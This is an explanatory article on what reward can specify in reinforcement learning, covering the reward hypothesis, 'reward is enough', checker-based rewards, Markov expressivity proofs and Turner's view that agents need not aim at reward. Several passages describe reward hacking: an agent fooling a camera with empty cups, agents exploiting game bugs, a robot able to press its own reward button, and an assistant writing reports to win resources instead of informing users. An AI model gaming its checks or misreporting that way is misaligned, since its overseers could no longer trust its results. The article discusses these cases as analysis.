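# What reward can specify in reinforcement learning, and how much depends on the agent

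## The reinforcement learning problem and the claims made for reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to behave well by acting and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result, after each action. The system has to discover by trial which actions bring reward, including those whose reward comes only many steps later, whereas in supervised learning it studies examples that come with correct answers. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robot control and energy storage, and cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to model goal-directed behaviour in people and animals.

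Reinforcement learning assumes that a goal can be expressed as a single number for the system to maximise. Researchers have made this assumption explicit as a claim about goals, called the reward hypothesis, and later extended it to a bolder claim about intelligence. Assessing either claim requires some technical terms.

### States, policies and returns

The learning system is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is part of the same machine. A robot's motors therefore count as environment, and so does the mechanism that computes its reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The sequence of observations and actions so far is the history.

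Suppose an office robot must deliver exactly one coffee. It starts at a desk with an empty gripper, drives to a machine down the corridor, fills a cup, drives back and sets the cup down. Delivering no cups or two cups counts as failure. The robot stays switched on after the delivery, so it could fetch a second cup.

A state describes the situation at one step. It has the Markov property when it contains everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. For the coffee robot, its position and whether it holds a cup are enough, because together with the chosen action they determine where the robot will be and what it will hold a step later. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting state. Without the reward function, it describes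 an environment but doesn't define what counts as success.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state or, more generally, after each history. The agent searches through the possible policies. Even a problem with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million.

To compare policies the agent needs to turn a stream of rewards into one figure. The usual figure is the return, the sum of rewards with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

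G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the robot stands at the machine with a full cup, receives a reward of 1 when it delivers the cup and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.9. If the cup reaches the desk at the third step, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it arrives at the fifth step, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

The value of a policy is its expected return, so the probability of each outcome matters. Suppose the three-step route passes through a crowded corridor where the robot spills the coffee one time in five and earns nothing, while the five-step route is safe. With γ at 0.9, the fast route has a value of 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648, slightly below the safe route's 0.656. If γ is 0.8 instead, the values become 0.512 and 0.410, and the fast route is clearly better. With γ at 1, a cup that arrives after an hour earns as much as one that arrives after a minute. The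 discount factor is therefore part of the goal, although people often treat it as a technical setting.

Values also satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state under a policy equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Dynamic programming algorithms use this recursion to compute the values of earlier states from those of later ones, which avoids evaluating every possible future separately. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value from any state.

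### Rewards that look only at the present step

The recursion works because the reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. This is called a Markov reward. A history-based reward may depend on anything that has happened since the start.

The coffee task shows why the difference matters. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it sets a full cup on the desk. After the first delivery, it stands at the desk with an empty gripper, the same state it started in. A Markov reward must be the same for the second trip as for the first, so a robot that maximises it will keep delivering coffee. Changing the amounts does not help, because any reward that makes the trip worthwhile from that state makes it worthwhile again. The state has the Markov property, since it is enough to predict the robot's next position and load, but it does not record whether coffee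 has already been delivered. That fact has no effect on the robot's movements and matters only to the person who wanted one coffee.

The designer can fix this by writing a history-based reward that gives +1 for the first cup and −1 for each later cup, or by adding a flag to the state, "coffee already delivered", which makes the same reward Markov. Either way, something has to record the delivery, and the robot's policy needs access to that record. If the reward mechanism counts cups while the policy depends only on the robot's position and load, the reward is correct but the robot can't act on it.

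Even with these repairs available, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defends the restriction to Markov rewards, partly because they are standard in the field and partly because several sciences think of reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel. A stronger reason is that rewards based on histories are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. With only 20 combinations of observation and action per step, there are more than ten trillion histories of ten steps, so an agent will hardly ever meet the same one twice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) adds that a history-based reward can require a complete memory of the past, in which case a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

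### Two hypotheses

Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004, and Michael Littman took it up in 2017. It holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives step by step. Sutton's wording is that goals can be "well thought of" in this way, which makes the claim milder than it sounds. The hypothesis can be true of a marathon runner who keeps no running total in her head, as long as some reward function ranks ways of behaving as her goal ranks them. Bowling and colleagues interpret the hypothesis as the precise claim that, for any preference over outcomes, there exist a reward function and a discount function that rank one policy above another exactly when the preference favours it.

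David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in 2021. It holds that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* uses the passage listing them as its epigraph.

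The reward hypothesis and the reward-is-enough hypothesis make different claims, though Sutton contributed to both and people sometimes cite them interchangeably. The reward hypothesis is about goals, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds a learning machine. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about intelligence and where abilities come from. Someone could accept that every goal has a reward function and still hold that perception or language has to come from something other than the pursuit of reward. Someone could also consistently believe that maximising a rich enough reward produces every ability we call intelligent, but that some goals have no reward function that captures them.

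John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Sutton gave nearly the same definition in a conversation published by AIhub. Bowling and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and all goals are reward maximisation, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. The conclusion follows from these premises, but solving reinforcement learning means building an agent that does well on whatever reward it receives, so nearly all the difficulty remains in building the agent.

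### Alice, Bob and three questions

Abel and colleagues study the reward hypothesis through a thought experiment in which Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he gets. Alice translates the task into a reward function, and perhaps picks a discount factor, and Bob learns from the reward signal as he interacts with the world. A plain-language post with the same title by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) gives examples of what Alice might have in mind, such as an instruction to balance a pole or any winning position on a chessboard.

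Having two characters keeps the task separate from the reward. Alice defines the task, and the reward is only a signal for conveying it to Bob. Alice may know every detail of the environment and use that knowledge to define her task, while Bob sees less and can represent less. In the coffee example, Alice remembers the first cup, but Bob does not if he perceives only his position and what he is carrying.

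Alice and Bob make it easier to separate three questions that are often conflated in discussions of reward: expressiveness, learnability and attribution.

**Expressiveness** concerns whether a suitable reward function exists. For Abel and colleagues, a reward function expresses a task in a given environment when the values or returns it produces, measured from the starting state, satisfy the task's constraints. In one of their examples, the task is to reach the goal square as quickly as possible in a small grid world that also has a fire square. This instruction identifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still forever, and Alice probably cares about the difference. They therefore let a task be a sorting or ranking of behaviours, and prove that no Markov reward function can express some of these tasks.

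Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preference over policies that the whole reward function produces. If Alice doubles every reward, every policy keeps its rank, so she has stated the same goal. They compare reward to the syntax of a sentence and the preference to its meaning. They also note that expressiveness is only one criterion for judging a language for goals, and that Markov rewards have been used in large part because they are easy to compute with.

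**Learnability** asks whether an agent can find a good policy from the reward in feasible time. This question can remain open even when expressiveness is settled. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw states the task completely, yet the game is far too large for any computer to calculate optimal play throughout. Or suppose that Bob picks among four moves at random, that exactly one sequence of twenty moves delivers the coffee, and that he earns nothing until it does. Such a reward is called sparse because it is zero except on rare events. His chance per attempt is one in 4²⁰, or roughly one in 1.1 trillion, so he will almost certainly never find the sequence, even though Alice's reward expresses her task correctly.

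She could help Bob by rewarding progress. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, distinguish reward that defines the task from reward that serves as bread crumbs on the way to it. Their study mainly covers the first kind and leaves learning for later. If Bob gets a bonus for each step towards the coffee machine and loses nothing for stepping back, he can collect bonuses by pacing up and down the corridor. Abel and Ho illustrate the same problem with a runner who wants to beat yesterday's time but does not mind getting slower in between. They cite a 1999 result by Ng and co-authors on how to avoid it. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent then gains reward for progress and loses it for backsliding, while the optimal policies stay the same. Two reward functions can thus express the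 same task but differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them.

**Attribution** is the question of how much of an agent's success comes from the reward and how much from the agent. It has had the least attention of the three, possibly because, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the field concentrates on modelling environments at the expense of agents. Two robots might receive identical rewards for fetching a coffee, but one starts with a floor plan and a working navigation system, and the other with random motor commands. The first may succeed on its first morning and the second after a million attempts, if ever. The reward is the same for both, so it cannot explain that gap, but it does explain why either robot heads for the coffee machine instead of somewhere else. A percentage split between reward and agent would mean little here,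 because neither achieves anything without the other. An experimenter can instead hold one fixed, change the other, and measure what happens.

Alice can tell Bob that the machine is at the end of the corridor by rewarding him for steps in that direction, or by building the knowledge into his initial policy or his initial estimates of value. A study that counts this knowledge as part of the reward could credit the reward with a much larger share of Bob's success in delivering the cup than a study that counts it as part of the agent.

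## The argument that any solvable task reduces to reward, and the objections to it

Alice doesn't need to know how to do a task to reward Bob for doing it. She may not know how he should steer around the furniture, but she can tell whether there is one full cup of coffee on her desk. A checker is a procedure for determining from the outcome of an attempt whether the task was done. There is a short argument that any task with a checker can be posed as a reinforcement learning problem.

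### From a checker to a reward

Suppose every attempt ends after at most T steps, and let h stand for the full history of an attempt. The checker C returns C(h) = 1 for a success and C(h) = 0 for a failure. Alice pays nothing during the attempt and pays C(h) at its last step. With a discount factor of 1, the return equals C(h), and the value of a policy π is

V(π) = 1 × P(C(h) = 1) + 0 × P(C(h) = 0) = P(C(h) = 1)

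where the probabilities refer to the histories that π produces. The value of a policy is therefore its chance of passing the check, and the policy with the highest value is the one most likely to succeed. If one policy delivers the coffee in 95 attempts out of 100 and another in 80, their values are 0.95 and 0.80. Nothing in the derivation depends on coffee, so it works just as well for a chess game or a mathematical proof.

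Unless the discount factor is 1 or all attempts last equally long, the reward also favours speed. In the corridor example, a discount factor of 0.8 gave the fast route a higher return although it was less reliable.

The size of the rewards matters too. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses the game-playing program AlphaZero as a leading example. In Go, AlphaZero receives 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This ranks policies by their chance of winning if draws are impossible, but chess has draws. If a draw gives a reward of 0, a player who wins half its games and loses the other half has a value of 0, the same as a player who always draws. A checker that accepts only wins would give them 0.5 and 0. Alice therefore has to decide what counts as success before she can reduce the task to reward.

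The checker reads the whole history, so its reward depends on that history. The reduction is therefore consistent with the proof by Abel and colleagues that some tasks have no Markov reward.

### What the checker must be able to do

The checker has to be one that can be run. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, describes a task where this fails: writing a program that is a reinforcement learning agent, which he defines as returning an action for every possible history. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does this. A checker that tried the program on one history after another would never finish. Alexander gets around this by requiring a proof that the program meets the definition, since a computer can verify a proof line by line. That changes the task, because a working program is now rejected if its author can't prove that it works.

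The check also has to depend on whether the task was done, because V(π) is the probability of passing the check, which may differ from the probability of doing the task. Suppose a camera above the desk accepts any upright cup. A policy that sets down an empty cup 99% of the time then has a higher value (0.99) than one that brings real coffee 90% of the time (0.90). A more capable agent makes the problem worse, since it is more likely to discover that an empty cup passes. Alexander mentions agents that exploited bugs in video games and image classifiers that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours.

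Success must also become apparent at some point. "Keep the office plant alive for a year" can be checked when the year ends. "Never spill coffee" can't be confirmed this way, because one spill proves failure but no finite stretch without a spill proves success. Alice can set a deadline or reward Bob for each day without a spill, but that is a slightly different task. Silver and colleagues hold that in long or endless streams of experience an agent can't learn without intermediate feedback. The checker gives no feedback before the last step, so it can specify a task correctly and still be very hard to learn from. A yes-or-no verdict also avoids weighing several objectives against one another, which is the focus of Peter Vamplew and co-authors' objection to scalar reward.

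All these conditions concern whether a task is checkable, meaning that some procedure can detect success. A task is solvable if some policy succeeds at it. Neither property implies the other. It is easy to check two proposed prime factors of a thousand-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody has a practical way to find the factors of most such numbers. It is also easy to check whether two even numbers have an odd sum, but no such pair exists. The reward for finding one is well defined, but every policy has a value of 0 and is therefore optimal.

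Some tasks are easier to do than to check. A beginner can write a program that halts on every input by leaving out loops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so the checker reduction doesn't fully cover this task. A reward for it still exists, but building one requires starting from a solution.

### A reward that already contains the answer

Take any deterministic policy π that solves the task, and pay the agent 1 whenever it does what π would do:

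R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that departs from π only once, at the third step, loses 0.81 and gets 9.19. So π is optimal, and any policy that acts differently in a state it reaches has a lower return. If π depends on history, the same construction works with histories in place of states.

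It is therefore easy to show that a suitable reward exists, but to give the right rewards, Alice has to know what π does in every situation, and if she knows that, she can install π in Bob and skip the learning. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a set of teaching notes, makes the same point about telling an agent directly what to do, which requires an all-knowing "oracle". Anyone who has one has already solved the problem. Alexander considers an environment that rewards an agent for typing out the source code of one particular learning agent, character by character. He rejects it as a way of teaching agent design because it takes no ingenuity, just as copying a fixed strategy is not learning chess.

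The twenty-move example from the previous section shows how much of the solution this kind of reward reveals. With a reward only at the end, Bob would almost certainly never find the right sequence. With the copying reward, he learns after each move whether it was right, so he needs at most 4 × 20 = 80 tries if he can retry from the same spot. But to write that reward, Alice has to specify one move out of four, twenty times over, which takes 40 bits, the same number as writing down the solution. Her checker contains none of those moves because it only has to recognise a full cup.

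Many practical rewards fall between these two. Silver and colleagues allow people to supply the reward, including for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. A person who tastes the finished coffee acts as a checker, while one who watches every move and approves those she would have made herself comes close to copying her policy into the reward. Both send the agent a stream of numbers, so we can't tell how much of the solution a person put into the reward just from knowing that the agent learned from it.

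Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can induce any behaviour with a reward chosen for the purpose, such as one for each correctly identified object or grammatical sentence. They make the much stronger claim that such abilities arise from a simple reward that was not designed to produce them.

### The argument from rich environments

"Reward is enough" argues that the natural world is so complex that an agent needs a wide range of abilities to collect much reward in it. Behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore include those abilities, even if the reward measures something as simple as hunger.

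A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them on branches and in snow, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff about where they are so that other animals don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones in clutter and glare. It may also learn to understand language, because conversation can warn it of a coming mess, and learn to encourage young children to make less mess.

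Researchers have more often given each ability its own objective, such as classifying labelled images for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains more because it shows why an ability is worth having. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for an animal when it is swimming than when it is walking, but a standard classification score doesn't reflect the difference. A single goal also changes what counts as social skill. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. An agent that treats the other players as part of its environment can do better by exploiting their mistakes.

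Their best evidence comes from Go. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero maximised only the result of each game, and it developed new openings and a way of balancing attack against defence. The same algorithm acquired different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe. This is good evidence that a reward with no strategy in it can lead to varied and well-integrated skill. But Go is a small, fully visible world with exact rules, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face.

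They also expect intelligence to be fairly insensitive to the choice of reward. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually build a corporation. But that would take an extremely capable agent. A weaker one might do best by sweeping the nearest beach every morning, and the reward would then lead it to develop little beyond decent eyesight. Silver and colleagues themselves define the agent as bounded, with limited memory and time to think, so the best it can do depends on those limits as well as on its environment.

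Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better name, which also recognizes the environment's role. According to the slides, the natural world is a rich enough environment, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are not.

Silver and colleagues deliberately leave the agent unspecified. They define a good agent as one that collects a lot of reward, perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. The agent may have innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. They conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, which they say depends on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive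 biases, the assumptions that shape how it generalises.

The paper therefore makes two separate claims. The first is about what the best behaviour in a rich environment would include, and it could be true even if no agent ever found that behaviour. The second is about what real learners will achieve, and settling it takes experiments.

### Reinforcement learning as a way of stating problems

One objection is that reinforcement learning is a way of stating problems and offers no particular method for solving them. The blog post *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important* treats this as a virtue. In its general form, where observations and rewards may depend on the whole history, reinforcement learning covers nearly every problem in artificial intelligence. This generality also means that no method can solve every reinforcement learning problem. For example, image classification is a special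 case in which the observation is an image, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. If the labels follow no pattern, nothing an agent learns from old images helps with new ones.

This generality counts against the hypothesis. Predicting the next word of a text also fits the framework, with a reward that increases with the probability the system gave to the actual next word. If almost any learning system maximises some reward, reward maximisation can't explain why only a few become intelligent.

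Sutton accepted the description in the AIhub conversation. When the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked why the paper didn't discuss how an agent builds internal models, Sutton answered that reward is "enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". He compared reinforcement learning to the most abstract of David Marr's levels of explanation, which covers what a system computes and why, but not its algorithm or hardware. A problem statement can still be useful, and this one rules out prediction alone, which Silver and colleagues point out provides no principle for choosing actions.

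The reply successfully defends the claim about ideal behaviour, but not the conjecture about real learners. That conjecture is about methods, and a general problem statement does not support it.

### The charge that the claim is circular

Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". In his reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the scholar in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton gave the charge some support when he told Hanson that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

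The definition makes one version of the claim true automatically, but it doesn't settle whether a squirrel needs memory or a kitchen robot needs language, because nobody defines memory or language as the maximisation of reward. An experimenter could test such claims by comparing the best return that agents reach with and without an ability. In the one-coffee task, Bob will lose reward if he can't remember the first delivery, so the task requires memory. If each attempt ends with the first delivery, remembering it earns him nothing. Silver and colleagues run no such comparisons, and they write that the squirrel must "presumably" have the abilities they list. Roitblat is right that they offer illustrations more than evidence, but the claims they illustrate can be tested one environment at a time.

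He also doubts that every ability exists because it solved a problem. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point about evolution using the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where arches meet. Artists decorated them, but the spaces exist only because arches leave gaps. Some abilities may likewise be side effects of how a brain is built. The hypothesis allows for a few of these, since it covers "most if not all" abilities, but reward would not explain them.

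More concretely, Roitblat disputes the claim by AlphaZero's developers that it learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. They gave it the rules of the game, a neural network that turns a board position into a probability for each move, a procedure for searching the tree of possible continuations, and a copy of itself to play against. It never had to find out that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Winning was a sufficient reward for an agent that started with all of this. In the terms of the previous section, the rules belong to the environment, while the network and the tree search belong to the agent.

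A reader commenting on the TechTalks article replies that the hypothesis never assumed a blank slate, and that survival and reproduction shaped the mechanisms animals inherit. This is a reasonable answer for animals, but human engineers shaped AlphaZero's mechanisms.

Roitblat also argues that reward can select among actions but can't create them, so a mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The mouse is limited by its body, which counts as part of the environment. Within such limits, an agent can still combine simple actions into behaviour that nobody supplied. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves but not the openings it discovered. Even Bob's four moves combine into far more sequences than Alice could list. But which sequences Bob tries depends on his policy and how he explores, so Roitblat has identified something here that reward alone does not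 provide.

### Whether reward can teach the design of agents

People design reinforcement learning agents, and doing it well takes intelligence. Alexander argues that if reward is enough for every ability people have, it must be enough for this one, so some environment should reward agents for designing agents. A supporter who shows that reward can teach an agent chess must then show that it can teach an agent to design chess learners, then that it can teach an agent to design those designers, and so on. Because this sequence never ends, supporters cannot establish the claim by confirming one ability at a time.

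Alexander sketches an environment that might break the regress. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment picks a number k and shows it to the parent agent.
2. The parent uses exactly k keystrokes to write a child agent, together with a proof that the child is an agent.
3. A measure f scores how good the child is.
4. The parent receives the score as its reward, or −1 if the proof or the program is missing.

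Because k is fixed in advance, the parent saves no time by writing a short child, so it can't collect more reward by writing many easy ones. Suppose a child that scores 1 takes ten keystrokes and a child that scores 2 takes a hundred. If k weren't fixed, the parent could write ten short children in the time it takes to write one long one, and collect a reward of 10 instead of 2.

The difficulty is that f is another checker. The best-known candidate, a measure of universal intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives more weight to the simple ones. No computer can calculate it exactly, although Legg and Joel Veness have described a computable approximation. Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues offer no measure, which leaves it unclear what they mean by a "sufficiently powerful" agent.

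One possible reply is that an agent might learn to design other agents as a means to some other goal, as the pebble collector might learn to build machines. Alexander answers that a clever agent could find a way to reach that goal without designing agents, so we could be confident that it would learn agent design only if we rewarded agent design directly. The worry is fair, but it applies equally to the squirrel's memory and the robot's language, and so to the whole argument from rich environments.

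A more practical reply is that human researchers also lack a universal measure and test their agents on a limited set of problems. An environment could run each child for a fixed time on a hundred tasks and give the parent the child's average score as its reward. A computer can calculate this reward, and a parent that scores well has designed agents in the ordinary sense, though perhaps only ones suited to those hundred tasks. Alexander's objection therefore doesn't show that the required reward is impossible. However, the existence of the reward doesn't settle whether an agent could learn from it.

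### One reward for several jobs

A suitable reward may exist but be impractical to obtain. A young songbird has to learn the right notes and divide its time between practising and looking for food. Suppose its brain gives more reward for a better song. This teaches the notes, but a bird that sings badly gets little reward from practising, so it leaves to forage when it most needs practice. Giving more reward for a worse song keeps the bird practising but teaches it to sing badly. Songbirds seem to avoid this conflict by sending one signal to the brain area that controls the notes and a different one to the area that controls whether the bird practises.

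Perception raises a similar problem. If the sight of a spider produces a negative reward, and every part of the brain learns to avoid negative reward, the visual system can avoid it by no longer recognising spiders. Similarly, an artificial assistant that earns reward only for inventing a better solar panel has a reason to write reports that win it more resources rather than reports that inform its users. Its designers might prefer to train its choice of words with a separate signal for honesty.

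A far-sighted agent could handle the songbird's problem with one reward. Suppose a day of foraging earns 3, while a day of practice earns 1 and makes singing worth 1 more on each of the next ten days. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9, so practice is worth about 6.9, compared with 3 for foraging. But the bird has to discover this within one short life, before it has seen any benefit, unless evolution has given it a second signal that makes the discovery unnecessary.

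The spider case also has an answer. If the negative reward comes from being bitten rather than from seeing the spider, a bird or a person that stops seeing spiders will be bitten more often, so the reward favors accurate vision. The danger arises when the reward is computed from the output of the same faculty it trains.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may learn by predicting its observations, and that its internal reward may differ from its designer's goal, as long as the internal reward serves that goal. The bird's two signals would then be part of its method for maximising a single external reward. This saves the hypothesis, but the external reward now only defines success, and much of the learning depends on how the agent arranges its signals internally.

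What the hypothesis claims also depends on what counts as an animal's external reward. If it is reproductive success over many generations, then human beings already show that reward can produce intelligence, and the hypothesis adds little to the theory of natural selection. If it is a signal that the animal learns from during its life, the claim is stronger and, for brains, probably wrong as it stands, since brains also contain innate circuits and learn a great deal by prediction. Silver and colleagues use both meanings, suggesting that fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with and that learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain develops into an adult's.

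Alexander disputes even the evolutionary version, arguing that natural selection involves no reward and that no number is an obvious substitute for one. It is unclear whether an organism with 20 weak children is fitter than one with 3 strong children. A mutation that increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat can spread for many generations, until a heat wave kills every descendant.

### What an agent trained by reward aims at

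Even if reward produces capable behaviour, the agent need not want reward. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), bases this argument on how common learning algorithms use the number. A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy after each action a in a state s, in its simplest form by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, G is the return that followed the action, and the last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. A large positive return strengthens whatever led to the action, which Turner describes by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The return enters only as a multiplier, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward.

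Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because training has never reinforced seeking the button, and because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer clears rubbish. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task unrewarded, and he doubts that training will usually produce one.

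Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy, and an optimal policy would press the button if that yielded the most reward. Turner answers that the conditions of these convergence theorems don't hold in the real world. The theorems imply that an agent would cross the globe for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but they assume that it tries every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

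Another counterargument, that training selects for agents that earn high reward, does not show that those agents pursue reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being put in a bin. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the people it produced mostly pursue other things.

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. An agent that learns to predict reward and then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at something very close to reward. Turner also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake. He makes a convincing case that agents trained by reward need not aim at it, but a less convincing case that they won't.

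None of this refutes Silver and colleagues, whose hypothesis describes an agent's behaviour rather than its internal goals. A squirrel can maximise satiation without any concept of satiation. But Turner does undermine the inference from the reward Alice wrote to the goal Bob ends up with. Suppose every coffee cup in the office is red while Bob is learning. A Bob who seeks coffee and a Bob who seeks red cups would earn the same reward at every step, so no amount of training in that office could distinguish them. If Alice later buys blue cups, the first Bob will keep delivering coffee and the second will look for something red. Which Bob she has depends on how he generalises from his training.

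## Proofs that some tasks have no Markov reward

Alice can reward Bob for copying a policy, so any task that amounts to a single policy based on the current state has a Markov reward, apart from a complication about states that Bob never reaches. In other tasks, Alice would accept several policies, or she cares how the policies she rejects compare with one another. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some of these tasks have no Markov reward.

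### Three kinds of task

The proofs assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, and deterministic policies that choose an action based only on the current state. Alice can state her task in one of three ways.

She can name a set of acceptable policies, which splits all policies into good and bad. She can partially order policies, for instance by ranking a few as excellent, some as decent and some as ones Bob must avoid, and leaving the rest unranked. Or she can partially order trajectories, which are sequences of N states and actions that begin in the starting state. Ordering trajectories suits instructions about how Bob should reach a goal, such as getting there safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty.

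A reward function realises an ordering of policies if their values, measured from the starting state, follow the order Alice gave, including any ties she specified. For trajectories, the discounted return over the N steps replaces the value. For a set of acceptable policies, there are two possible criteria. Under the equal criterion, all good policies must have the same value, and every bad policy must have a lower one. Under the range criterion, good policies may differ in value as long as the worst of them has a higher value than the best bad policy. Any reward that meets the equal criterion also meets the range criterion. Abel and colleagues treat the equal criterion as standard because it makes a set of acceptable policies a special case of an ordering, one with only two ranks.

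The whole ordering matters in practice because training rarely finds the best possible policy in a complex problem such as robotics, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training may produce.

### A two-state task without a Markov reward

The central counterexample has two states, which alternate whatever the agent does, and two actions in each state. For example, suppose Bob works a morning shift and an evening shift every day, and on each shift he either cleans the kitchen or restocks it. Alice wants both jobs done every day and doesn't mind which comes first. She therefore accepts two of Bob's four policies, cleaning in the morning and restocking in the evening, or the reverse.

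Let c₁ and r₁ be the rewards for cleaning and restocking in the morning, and c₂ and r₂ the rewards for the same jobs in the evening. Bob starts in the morning, so the morning reward arrives at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. Its total weight is A = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and the evening reward's is B = γ/(1 − γ²). When γ is 0.9, A is about 5.26 and B about 4.74. The last column of the table gives the values if Alice gives a reward of 1 for cleaning in the morning, 1 for restocking in the evening and nothing else.

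| Morning, evening | Acceptable | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, restock | yes | Ac₁ + Br₂ | 10 |
| restock, clean | yes | Ar₁ + Bc₂ | 0 |
| clean, clean | no | Ac₁ + Bc₂ | 5.26 |
| restock, restock | no | Ar₁ + Br₂ | 4.74 |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to A(c₁ + r₁) + B(c₂ + r₂). The values of the two unacceptable policies have the same sum, because each pair uses each of the four rewards exactly once. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair's sum would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards satisfies either criterion.

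The reward in the example column ranks one acceptable policy first and the other last, below both policies that Alice rejects. This hardly matters if Bob learns perfectly, since he ends up doing both jobs. But if he falls short of the optimum, he may settle on cleaning twice a day, which this reward ranks above a schedule Alice would have been happy with.

A different discount factor wouldn't help, because it changes only A and B, and these cancel. Abel and colleagues add that the task still can't be expressed even if Alice can change how the actions move Bob between the two states.

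If Alice relaxes her demands and accepts everything except restocking twice, a reward can meet the range criterion but not the equal criterion. A reward of 1 for cleaning and 0 for restocking meets the range criterion, because it gives the three good policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the bad one 0. The equal criterion would require the three good policies to tie. If "clean, clean" ties with "clean, restock", the two evening rewards must be equal. If it also ties with "restock, clean", the two morning rewards must be equal too, and then restocking twice has the same value as the good policies.

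The same cancellation prevents any Markov reward from ranking both good days above both bad ones as trajectories. Each day's return is a sum such as c₁ + γr₂, and the returns of the two good days add up to the same total as those of the two bad days.

Bob can carry out either acceptable schedule without remembering anything, since he only has to know which shift he is on. In the one-coffee task, however, no policy based only on his position and load delivers exactly one cup, so Alice can't name an acceptable policy. She can still rank trajectories, with one delivery above both none and two, but this ordering has no Markov reward either, because any Markov reward that makes the first trip worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile.

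### Mixtures and unreachable states

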